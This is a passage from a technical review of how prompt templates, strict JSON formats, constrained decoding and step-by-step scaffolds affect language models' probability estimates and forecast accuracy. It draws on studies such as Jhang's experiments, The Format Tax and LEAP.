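| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The other eight configurations were mostly small and medium-sized open models. Their share of extreme answers fell by 18 to 39 percentage points, and their average movement in response to evidence fell by 2.9 to 13.7 points. Overall, the template reduced extreme answers in all 15 configurations and reduced movement in 14, though the reduction in movement for Qwen3.5 4B is uncertain because some replies were missing. The remaining configuration, Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed no detectable change in movement.

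When asked for five estimates instead of one, the two smallest models in the table made smaller updates and also updated in the wrong direction more often. The share of updates in the wrong direction rose from 15% to 29% for Qwen3 8B and from 16% to 40% for OLMo-2 7B, but barely changed for GPT-6.1 Sol. With one estimate, Qwen3 8B gave exactly the same number before and after about 20% of the extra sentences, perhaps because it favoured a few round numbers. With five, this fell to about 5%.

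None of this shows whether the smaller updates are worse, because the people who wrote the extra sentences recorded only whether the probability should rise or fall, not by how much. Suppose that wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, and a model puts it at 90%. It then learns that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby, and answers 50% when asked for one estimate but 70% when asked for five. Asking for five made the answer better if the evidence supports 75%, but worse if it supports 45%. Even the recorded directions aren't fully reliable, since people who checked the original dataset judged about 9% of the opposing sentences to be supporting ones.

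The fall in extreme answers is just as hard to interpret, because some statements are nearly certain. Jhang draws the same conclusion and also suggests comparing how much answers change in response to evidence that should affect them and to information that shouldn't. A better template would preserve the effect of the evidence and reduce the effect of the other information, whereas a template that dampens everything would reduce both.

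The spread of the candidates does seem to carry some information in stronger models. In the last five rows of the table, the spread narrowed by 10% to 18% after a new fact. It was 6% to 11% wider when the same sentence began with "Someone said that". The two smallest models didn't show this pattern. Jhang looked for it only after seeing the main results, and there is no independent measure of uncertainty to check it against.

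### Tests across model configurations

The November study allows part of the comparison that *Hearsay or Fact?* called for. Jhang ran five experiments on six configurations and preregistered 45 tests on five of the configurations. Some of these tests compared asking for five weighted estimates with asking for one. None confirmed a difference between the templates on items about people such as Tomasz or items about random defaults, though the tests could have missed small effects.

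The hindsight experiment did find differences. In one condition, the prompt disclosed that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's shortfall from 100% was 10.7 points larger (interval 7.6 to 13.8). Of the 45 tests, only this one had an adjusted interval entirely beyond the smallest effect that Jhang had decided in advance was worth caring about. Averaging pulls estimates away from the ends of the scale, which may explain the larger shortfall. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's shortfall was 4.2 points smaller with five estimates, so averaging can't fully explain the differences.

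Another condition disclosed the outcome but asked the model to set it aside and reconstruct its prediction. Ideally, the answer would match the one the model gives without knowing the outcome. Asking for several estimates helped here. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort was 4.0 points too low on average when asked for one estimate and 0.5 points too high when asked for five.

Across the experiments, though, the template didn't reliably help models separate useful information from noise. In the anchoring results, its effect on how much random numbers shifted the estimates differed between models. It also weakened the response to an informed adviser, which is presumably useful, in gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

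### Requesting weights and averaging with them

Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one makes the model write a longer, more complicated reply and adds a program that averages the estimates. Jhang's preregistered suite P2-A measures the effects of these two changes separately. It tested Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6 on problems with computable answers. Some problems required Bayes' rule. The others required a weighted average over two groups, and Jhang presented each of these once with success rates and once with the matching failure rates. Both versions asked for the chance of success, so the correct answer was the same. The table gives average errors in percentage points, and the last column is the gap between a model's answers to the two versions.

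| What the model wrote | Bayes error | Framing error | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several candidates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several candidates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

On the Bayes problems, asking for several weighted candidates produced twice the error of asking for a single estimate. About half of the increase came from asking for weights, which raised the error by 2.75 points compared with asking for candidates alone (interval 1.75 to 3.79). Asking for weights also raised the framing error by 2.05 points and the gap by 3.88.

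To isolate the effect of averaging, Jhang took the replies that contained weights and computed both a weighted and a plain mean of the same candidates. The weighted mean was better by about 0.05 points on both kinds of problem. So asking for weights did harm, while the choice of average hardly mattered. A study that compared only the two averages would have missed that harm.

The reduction in framing error comes almost entirely from one model, Gemma. For single estimates, an average error of 7.89 over four equally weighted models is a total of 31.56 points. Weighted candidates lowered Gemma's error by 31.5 points, so the other three models must have had almost no error to begin with. For those three, weighted candidates raised the error from nearly zero to about 2.8 points on average. Unweighted candidates corrected Gemma's error just as well as weighted ones.

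The weights a model writes sometimes matter. In a development round with base-rate problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5's weighted mean was 0.88 points from the correct answer, while the plain mean of the same candidates was 5.89 points away. The model had probably found the answer, given it most of the weight and filled the other lines with values it treated as unlikely. The everyday inferences in *Hearsay or Fact?* gave a similar result. With gpt-oss-120b, the plain mean moved 5.9 points less than a single estimate, the weighted mean moved 2.3 points less, and the candidate with the highest weight moved 1.7 points more. Keeping the weights and checking the top candidate is therefore useful when a strong model writes the list.

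The harm from requesting weights also appears in a small experiment in *Hearsay or Fact?* with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on 30 items.

| What the model wrote | Movement, GPT-4o mini | Movement, GPT-4.1 mini | Spread of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 21.6 | 20.5 | – |
| Five estimates with weights | 13.2 | 12.0 | 15.2 and 22.3 |
| Five estimates, no weights | 18.7 | 18.3 | 6.6 and 7.9 |

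Removing the weights restored two thirds of the lost movement in one model and three quarters in the other. But removing them also cut the spread by more than half, so the list lost much of the variety it was meant to provide. Dropping only the rule that the weights must sum to 1 helped little.

Smaller changes in probability weren't always less informative. Jhang also used AUROC to measure how well the changes distinguished supporting sentences from opposing ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC was 0.863 with both one estimate and five weighted ones, although the changes were about two fifths smaller with five. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.906 to 0.855. GPT-4.1 mini's updates had apparently shrunk without becoming less informative, and a correction can undo that kind of shrinkage.

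One possible explanation, which Jhang offers only as a hypothesis, is that choosing values and weights at the same time is a lot to do in one reply. GPT-4.1 mini seems to have drafted its numbers in prose and then copied them into the template in 76% of replies with weights, compared with 26% of replies without them. The extra work may matter less for models that reason before answering. On the base-rate problems, asking for five weighted estimates raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by only 1.0 point and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's.

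### Giving the best estimate first

If the model's first number matters most, a template could ask for a single best estimate and then the list. This beat a single estimate alone in an early pilot, but not on a larger set of problems and scales. In the pilot, which used four Bayes stories, GPT-4o mini's error was 10.9 points with one estimate, 19.3 with a free list of five, and 7.3 when it gave its best estimate first and then five in ascending order. On the larger set, the errors were 15.7, 21.1 and 19.3 respectively.

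Jhang then ran a preregistered test, Block A of suite P1, on the four models from P2-A. Every template requested a list of candidates. Half also required a best estimate first, and half required ascending order, in all four combinations. Across the models, giving the best estimate first changed the Bayes error by −0.17 points (interval −1.6 to 1.4). Ascending order changed it by 0.51 points, also within the margin of error. Neither instruction reliably reduced the gap between success and failure wording, and ascending order widened that gap by 4.3 points for Qwen3 8B.

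The ordered version, with the best estimate first and the rest in ascending order, did make the lists more complete. In the larger exploratory set, 1.7% of its replies contained fewer than five candidates, compared with 16.6% of ordinary five-estimate replies.

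## Do JSON schemas and strict answer formats harm the judgement?

A program that collects forecasts has to find the probability in each reply, so many prompts require a strict format. The most common is JSON with a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. Example values in a schema may act as anchors, but the format itself can also affect the answer. The instruction to follow it may lead the model to reason less. The software may also use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. And if the schema puts the probability before the explanation, the model has to write the number before reasoning about the question.

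### What constrained decoding does to a probability

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose someone asks for the chance of a rare accident as a percentage, and the schema allows only whole numbers. Without the schema, the model would start its answer with "0" with probability 0.6, "1" with 0.3 and "2" with 0.1. After "0", it would continue to "0.5" nine times out of ten and otherwise stop. After "1" or "2", it would always stop.

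| Answer | No constraint | Discard invalid replies and retry | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 0.54 | – | – |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The model hardly ever answers 0% without constrained decoding, but does so 60% of the time with it. The software blocks the decimal point only after the model has written "0", when it is too late to choose "1" instead. Discarding invalid replies would make 1% the most common answer. Allowing decimals is the better solution here.

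The same thing can happen without any rounding. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) consider a model that writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. Constrained decoding gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because half of all strings start with 1 and only one of those is valid. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general rule that constrained decoding divides each valid answer's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. For 0% in the accident example, that gives 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.60.

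The distortion is largest when the model assigns little probability to the allowed tokens. In a toy example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), their combined probability was near zero at the start of the reply because the model would normally have begun with a sentence rather than a brace.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. The accident example fits this result because no whole number becomes less likely. But the proof considers only whether an answer is exactly right, while a forecast's score depends on how far off it is. If the best estimate is 1%, the model still writes exactly 1% in 30% of replies, but its average squared error more than doubles because answers of 0.5% have become 0%.

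### The instruction costs more than the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the accuracy lost to the format instruction separately from the accuracy lost to constrained decoding. Ten models answered questions in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. They answered in three ways: freely; with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX; and with such a prompt plus constrained decoding. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to the free answers, in percentage points, when the models answered without extended thinking.

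| Model | Format prompt | Format prompt and constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B (open) | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
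| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy on average, while the three newer closed models lost none from the prompt alone. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under constrained decoding came from the formats other than JSON. In XML, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem, and its math accuracy fell by 59 points.

For the open models, the format instruction in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for constrained decoding. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, so the losses weren't mainly due to unreadable answers.

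A likely reason is that the format disrupts the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and formatted replies, and the formatted reply was shorter in 71% of pairs. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format had made the reply much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, but it held with and without constrained decoding.

Nguyen and colleagues also blame the prompt. In their tests on open models, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when the prompt and format were the same. Their results on constrained decoding differ slightly from those of Lee and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their program can't extract it, so a decoder that enforces the format gains points by making answers extractable. Lee and colleagues try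 other ways of finding the answer before marking it wrong. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for separating format failures from wrong answers.

### Harder problems and longer schemas

The newer closed models may have avoided the loss because the problems were easy for them. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a format does harm when a model is already near the limit of its ability. Fan gave four models 100 hard competition problems and a JSON schema with 1,774 characters of instructions. The schema had fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A control prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three models with complete results.

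| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Most of Haiku's drop came from Fan's cap of 2,048 tokens per reply, which 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit. With a cap of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free reasoning. GPT-4o mini never hit the cap, and raising the cap hardly helped, so its drop must have another cause.

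Sonnet's apparent immunity is uncertain too. When Fan later repeated the long-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan suspects that Anthropic changed how it serves the model, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so the schema may have contributed.

Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, when it reasoned freely and 91.0% when it answered in JSON. It solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). This is only weak evidence that JSON can make strong models less accurate on problems near their limit.

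The length of the schema seems to matter more than JSON itself. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 when the schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field. In Fan's tests, Haiku scored 90.3% with a similarly short schema and 86.0% with free reasoning in the same batch. A forecasting template with a few fields is much closer to these short schemas than to Fan's long one.

### From lost accuracy to distorted confidence

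Both studies measured whether answers were correct but did not record the model's confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about probabilities. Suppose a format lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 55%. If its average stated confidence also falls from 90% to 55%, the format has made the model less capable but not overconfident. If its confidence stays at 90%, it is overconfident by 35 points. Strict formats may also harm forecasts less than mathematics, because forecasts depend less on long chains of exact steps.

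Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, did record confidence, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions that the prompt resolves and decline those that nobody can answer, such as whether a share price will rise. One test prompt left room for reasoning, while a stricter one required a decision and a probability inside answer tags, with no line for reasoning.

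| Prompt | Replies with reasoning | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for reasoning | 288 of 288 | About 90% | 95.8% |
| Strict answer tags | 0 of 288 | 84.0% | 57.2% |

With the strict prompt, accuracy was close to chance, but stated confidence hardly fell. Both figures pool 409 answers from seven versions of the model, whereas the reasoning counts come from one training run.

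However, the model had little chance to learn to express doubt. Its training examples contained only two probabilities, 90 when the answer was yes and 10 when it was no, and both mean 90% confidence in the answer. It sometimes wrote 50, 60, 70 or 80, but as Aggarwal notes, 84.0% reflects those training values more than a graded belief. A model with ordinary training might have lowered its confidence further. The strict prompt also offered a search tool, which the other prompt didn't, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

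Another of Aggarwal's prompts used the same tags with a line for a one-sentence reason, and all 240 replies gave a reason, so the tags themselves weren't the problem.

The format also affects token probabilities. Kim and Kang kept the answers and stated probabilities fixed and switched from the bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the switch changed the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.287, compared with an average gap of 0.304 under the bare question. The AUROC gap changed by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.145 under the bare question. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which signal had the better AUROC, and the intervals excluded a tie under both prompts.

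The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the position of the "Answer:" label. With the bare question, stated confidence had an AUROC 0.134 higher than token confidence on average. Moving the label from the prompt to the start of the reply changed this lead only to 0.153, but adding an instruction to give just a short guess left stated confidence 0.019 behind. Token probabilities from a JSON field therefore need testing in that same template. The stated probabilities were the same in every comparison, so these results don't show that a template distorts them.

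Models' stated confidence was 11.4 points higher on average when Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer under its standard name instead of another accepted name. A schema that forces answers into a standard spelling might therefore raise the confidence a model states afterwards.

### Probability first or reasoning first

An explanation written after the probability can't improve it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt on a car wash puzzle. Aggarwal's prompt that requested a one-sentence reason also asked for the probability first, so the reason couldn't correct the number. In one reply, the model wrote a probability of 50 and then explained, correctly, that the price had risen and so the answer was yes. When the prompt included a full panel of market indicators, the model wrote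 exactly 50 for 9 of the 11 questions whose answer was yes. With only two prices, it did so for 4 of the 11, so field order can't be the whole cause of these 50s.

A schema with no place for reasoning can do even more harm. When Fan asked for JSON that contained only an answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when Fan required it to answer through a function call, a structured message to another program, which it made without reasoning first. When the function was optional, the model usually didn't call it and scored 57%.

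When a model reports confidence in its own answer, the position of the confidence field also changes what the number means. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a rating given before the answer estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while a rating given afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is correct. In a forecast, the number refers to the same event wherever it appears, and only the information available to the model differs.

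Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence ratings given before and after the answer for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. The later ratings were generally better, but mostly by modest amounts. The largest gains were in mathematics, where the two closed models' ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. On logic questions, the closed models' AUROC was higher for the ratings given before the answer. Kale asked for the two ratings in separate prompts, so the comparison shows how much it helps to have an answer to look at, but not how swapping two fields in one schema would affect the ratings. None of these studies made that swap for forecasts.

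### Reasoning freely and formatting afterwards

The remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. This can be done with two calls, the first to get an answer in ordinary text and the second to convert it to JSON. One call can be enough if the model has a separate thinking phase before its visible reply. Lee and colleagues compared both methods with a single formatted reply across 72 combinations of open model, task and format.

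| Method | Average change in accuracy | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | +6.8 points | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Thinking before the reply | +9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

Thinking may also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the format, so its larger gain doesn't mean it is better at removing the harm caused by the format.

Fan also tested a single-prompt version that asks the model to think first and format second. GPT-4o mini scored 37.4% when it reasoned inside the long schema, 59.6% with free reasoning, and 56.7% with the single prompt, which therefore recovered 87% of the loss. Turning on extended thinking raised Opus 4.7's accuracy in JSON from 91.0% to 94.7%.

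Another one-call method leaves the decoder unconstrained until the model finishes its reasoning, then allows only valid JSON. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this adds fewer than 15 tokens, whereas a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens. Formatting after the reasoning isn't always better. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, Qwen3.5 9B scored 77% when it reasoned inside JSON and 91.6% when a second call did the formatting, but Qwen3 8B scored 78.4% inside JSON and 73.5% with the second call. The 77% is also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 27 points across different wordings of the prompt.

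All of these gains are in task accuracy. In a second call, the model may re-estimate or round the probability instead of copying it, which matters more for forecasts. Asking for the probability at the end of the free text and checking that the JSON field contains the same number would catch this.

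## Do step-by-step forecasting scaffolds make forecasts better or worse?

Scaffolds often prescribe reasoning steps for a model to follow before it writes a probability, such as finding the base rate (how often similar events have happened), listing reasons for and against, or splitting the question into parts. Many of these steps come from research on how people forecast well.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of these scaffolds. It compared 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, using the same 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The questions resolved in December 2024, after all four models' training data ended, and the models had no news to read. The control prompt asked only for a percentage in the form "Forecast: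 X%", and the other 37 each added or changed one idea.

Most of these ideas hardly mattered. In the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models, 34 of the 37 prompts changed the Brier score by 0.011 or less, and none improved it significantly. Two made it significantly worse:

- *Bayesian Reasoning* (+0.030) told the model to "start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge", and then to write an updated estimate after each new piece of information.
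- *Propose-Evaluate-Select* (+0.033) told it to "generate 5 candidate answers to the question, providing reasoning for each", weigh their strengths and weaknesses, and pick the most promising.

These are large effects for models whose average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, when answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A simpler analysis also found that three prompting methods helped: asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur (−0.019), asking for the base rate before the details (−0.016), and asking for a general principle to guide the reasoning (−0.015). But this analysis probably overstates the evidence, because it treats four models' answers to the same question as independent even though they share an outcome.

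### Decisive in the wrong direction

Most of the scaffolds moved forecasts away from 50% instead of flattening them towards it. The control forecasts were 13.4 percentage points from 50% on average. Of the 37 other prompts, 34 produced a larger average distance, up to 19.9 points for Bayesian Reasoning. Only two produced a smaller distance, with 13.3 points for repeating the question and 11.9 for a warning against anchoring.

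Writing out reasons may itself make a model's probabilities more extreme. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that when a model writes a rationale before choosing "Yes" or "No", the rationale often pushes the token probabilities close to 0 or 1.

More decisive forecasts aren't necessarily worse. Let d be a forecast's distance from 50%, written as a fraction. Its squared error is 0.25 + d² − d if the event turns out the way the forecast leans, and 0.25 + d² + d if it doesn't. A forecast of 70%, for example, scores 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Averaged over many questions,

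Brier score = 0.25 + cost − payoff,

where the cost is the average of d², and the payoff is the average of d, counted as negative when the forecast leans the wrong way. A model pays the cost whether or not it is right.

We can calculate the cost from the mean and standard deviation that Schoenegger and colleagues report for each prompt, and then use the Brier score to get the payoff. The table shows both for five prompts, using each prompt's simple average difference from the control. The third decimal is approximate because the models refused to answer a few questions.

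| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score | Change in cost | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.025 | +0.027 | +0.002 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | 17.5 points | +0.028 | +0.015 | −0.013 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | −0.016 | +0.017 | +0.033 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 points | −0.016 | +0.012 | +0.028 |
| Warning against anchoring | 11.9 points | −0.005 | −0.003 | +0.002 |

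Bayesian Reasoning moved forecasts far from 50%, but the added confidence carried almost no information about the outcomes. Propose-Evaluate-Select moved forecasts in the wrong direction on balance, while a plain instruction to reason step by step moved them almost exactly as far in the right direction. The distance from 50% therefore doesn't show whether a scaffold makes forecasts worse.

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the calculation. Double counting could also explain the result. The models had no access to news, so every "new piece of information" had to come from their training, and these pieces probably overlapped. Suppose a model starts at 50% and produces a fact that is twice as likely to be true if the event will happen as if it won't. It should update to 67%. If it then restates the same fact in two other forms and updates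 each time, it ends at 89%.

Jhang's template averages its five estimates, but Propose-Evaluate-Select made the model choose one of five candidates, so a persuasive but wrong candidate can decide the forecast. Forecasts were also slightly worse (+0.009) with a similar prompt that asked for three answers reached by different routes and then the most consistent one, though this difference could be chance.

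#### Lower probabilities may explain part of the gain

The five prompts with the highest average forecasts all scored worse than the control in the main analysis, and the six with the lowest all scored better. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control, 42.8% with the base-rate prompt and 47.6% with Bayesian Reasoning. We would expect this pattern if the models overestimated the chance of "yes" and most of the events didn't happen.

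Newer models have shown that tendency on other questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tested five models on about 1,500 questions, of which 29.2% resolved to yes. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%.

If 35% of the events in the 2024 test had happened, lowering every control forecast by 2.5 points would have improved the Brier score by about 0.005, roughly a third of the improvement from the base-rate prompt. Asking for a base rate may help partly by leading the model to account for the fact that most proposed changes don't happen, which would be less useful on questions with a different mix of outcomes.

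### Examples, warnings and odds

One of the 37 prompts showed three worked examples, with answers of 65%, 40% and 55%. It had no significant effect on accuracy (+0.007). The examples didn't act as a simple anchor, because moving every forecast towards them would have made the forecasts less varied, and the standard deviation instead rose from 18.5 to 19.3 points. The average forecast also rose, from 45.3% to 47.2%, which could reflect a slight pull towards the examples. The experiment only compared these examples with no examples, so it can't show what would have happened if the three answers had been 5%, 10% and 8%.

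An instruction not to favor round numbers unnecessarily also made no significant difference, though its estimated effect was harmful (+0.011). The warning against anchoring told the models to focus only on "the evidence provided", but the prompt provided none. This may be why their answers moved closer to 50%, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

One prompt promised a tip that rose from nothing for a forecast of 50% to $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Its forecasts were still only 16.0 percentage points from 50% on average, closer to 50% than those from the Bayesian Reasoning prompt, which offered no reward.

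Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the more promising ideas from the first study, while others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools or from earlier forecasting papers. Again, none improved accuracy significantly, and the reasoning models responded much like the others. In the first study, asking for a base rate and asking for step-by-step reasoning had each lowered the Brier score by 0.011, but combining them in the second study changed it by 0.000.

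A popular seven-step scaffold did no better (+0.004). It has the model rephrase the question, give reasons for "no", give reasons for "yes", weigh them, write an initial probability, check it for overconfidence and write a final one. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) used almost the same steps with GPT-5 and three other models but didn't compare them with a plain question.

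Only one of the longer prompts, written by expert human forecasters, made forecasts significantly worse (+0.023). The model had to state its odds for the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on final odds. The plain average difference was smaller (+0.016) and was not significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

The steps leave out half of the calculation. Suppose that a bill has a 60% chance of passing if the president supports it and a 10% chance otherwise, and that the chance of support is 20%. The overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The scaffold's steps cover the 60% but not the 10% or the chance of support. A model that considers mainly helpful conditions would then forecast too high. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the six models averaged between 41.5% and 44.8% over all prompts,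 which fits this explanation. The format may also have confused the models, since the same step required both final odds and a number from 0 to 100.

### Slots for a prior and a shift

Puzzles with known answers don't require real outcomes, and they can show more directly how a scaffold changes a number. In the exploratory round that compared five response scales, Jhang also tested a belief-updating scaffold with lines to fill in for a prior, the shift due to the evidence, and a final estimate. It included an instruction not to copy background percentages as the final answer. The table gives average errors in percentage points over all five scales.

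| Model | Bayes, plain | Bayes, scaffold | Weighted average, plain | Weighted average, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.1 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.7 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.3 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 29.8 |

The scaffold helped Nemotron on both tasks and harmed the three smaller models, mostly on the weighted averages. Nemotron ran with extended thinking switched off, so the scaffold's three lines may have given it room to reason. The reasoning model had almost no error without the scaffold, and four of its 70 scaffolded replies stopped mid-calculation without a final estimate.

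The harm on weighted averages makes sense because those problems contain no evidence to update on. If 60% of people belong to a group with a 50% success rate and the rest to a group with a 35% rate, the answer is 44%. A form with a line for "evidence shift" still requires a shift, so a weak model may treat the second group as evidence against the first and move its estimate too far. In suite P2-A, the open instruction to write out the arithmetic didn't require a shift, and it removed nearly all of the error on both kinds of problem.

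These results are less stable than they look in the table, because each Bayes figure comes from only eight stories. On the scale from 0 to 13, the scaffold *reduced* GPT-4o mini's Bayes error from 23.6 to 16.6 points and Qwen3 8B's from 23.0 to 16.7. In the four-story pilot, it had also lowered GPT-4o mini's error, from 10.9 to 6.4 points, but that finding reversed in the larger set.

### Updating outside the model

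If models are bad at updating, a program could do the updating for them. Bayes' rule takes a simple form when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ.

Each ratio is how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) derives a forecasting scaffold from this rule and takes the initial odds from a quantitative model.

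Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built and tested a system of this kind. A language model sees one piece of evidence at a time, without the other pieces or a running forecast, and labels how strongly that piece supports each possible answer. A program turns the labels into likelihoods and combines them with starting probabilities by Bayes' rule. The starting probabilities come from historical data where they exist, or else from a separate call in which the model sees no evidence. The program also groups evidence from a common source and keeps one piece from each group.

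Suppose the starting probability of a rate cut is 30%, and three articles have likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 0.5. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios raises them from 0.43 to 1.29, a probability of 56%. If another newspaper reprints the article with the ratio of 3 and the program counts both copies, the forecast rises to 79%. If the program leaves that article out, the forecast returns to 30%, so a reader can see how much the forecast depends on it.

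Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single call in which the model read all of the same evidence and wrote the forecast.

| Model | Brier score, one call | Brier score, LEAP | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 | 62.4% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 | 59.3% | 61.0% |
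| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.274 | 0.210 | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 | 63.1% | 71.3% |

LEAP made the forecasts less extreme, and on a smaller diagnostic set it cut the ECE from 0.184 to 0.088. The answer it ranked as most likely was also right more often for all five models, so it did more than flatten the forecasts. LEAP also lowered the Brier score by 0.13 to 0.24 when it used evidence that four existing agent programs had collected.

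The diagnostic set shows which parts matter.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One call | 0.269 |
| One call, with LEAP's starting probabilities | 0.251 |
| LEAP | 0.206 |
| LEAP without starting probabilities | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 |

LEAP was worse than the single call when it had no base rate. Giving the single call the same base rate closed just over a quarter of the gap. Counting shared sources more than once raised the ECE from 0.088 to 0.158, which supports the idea that double counting makes updated forecasts too extreme.

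Two things limit how far these results apply to forecasting. Some of the questions came from GAIA and BrowseComp, benchmarks where the task is to find an existing answer. Most of the models were also cheap, fast versions, which may have more trouble than the strongest models reading all the evidence at once.

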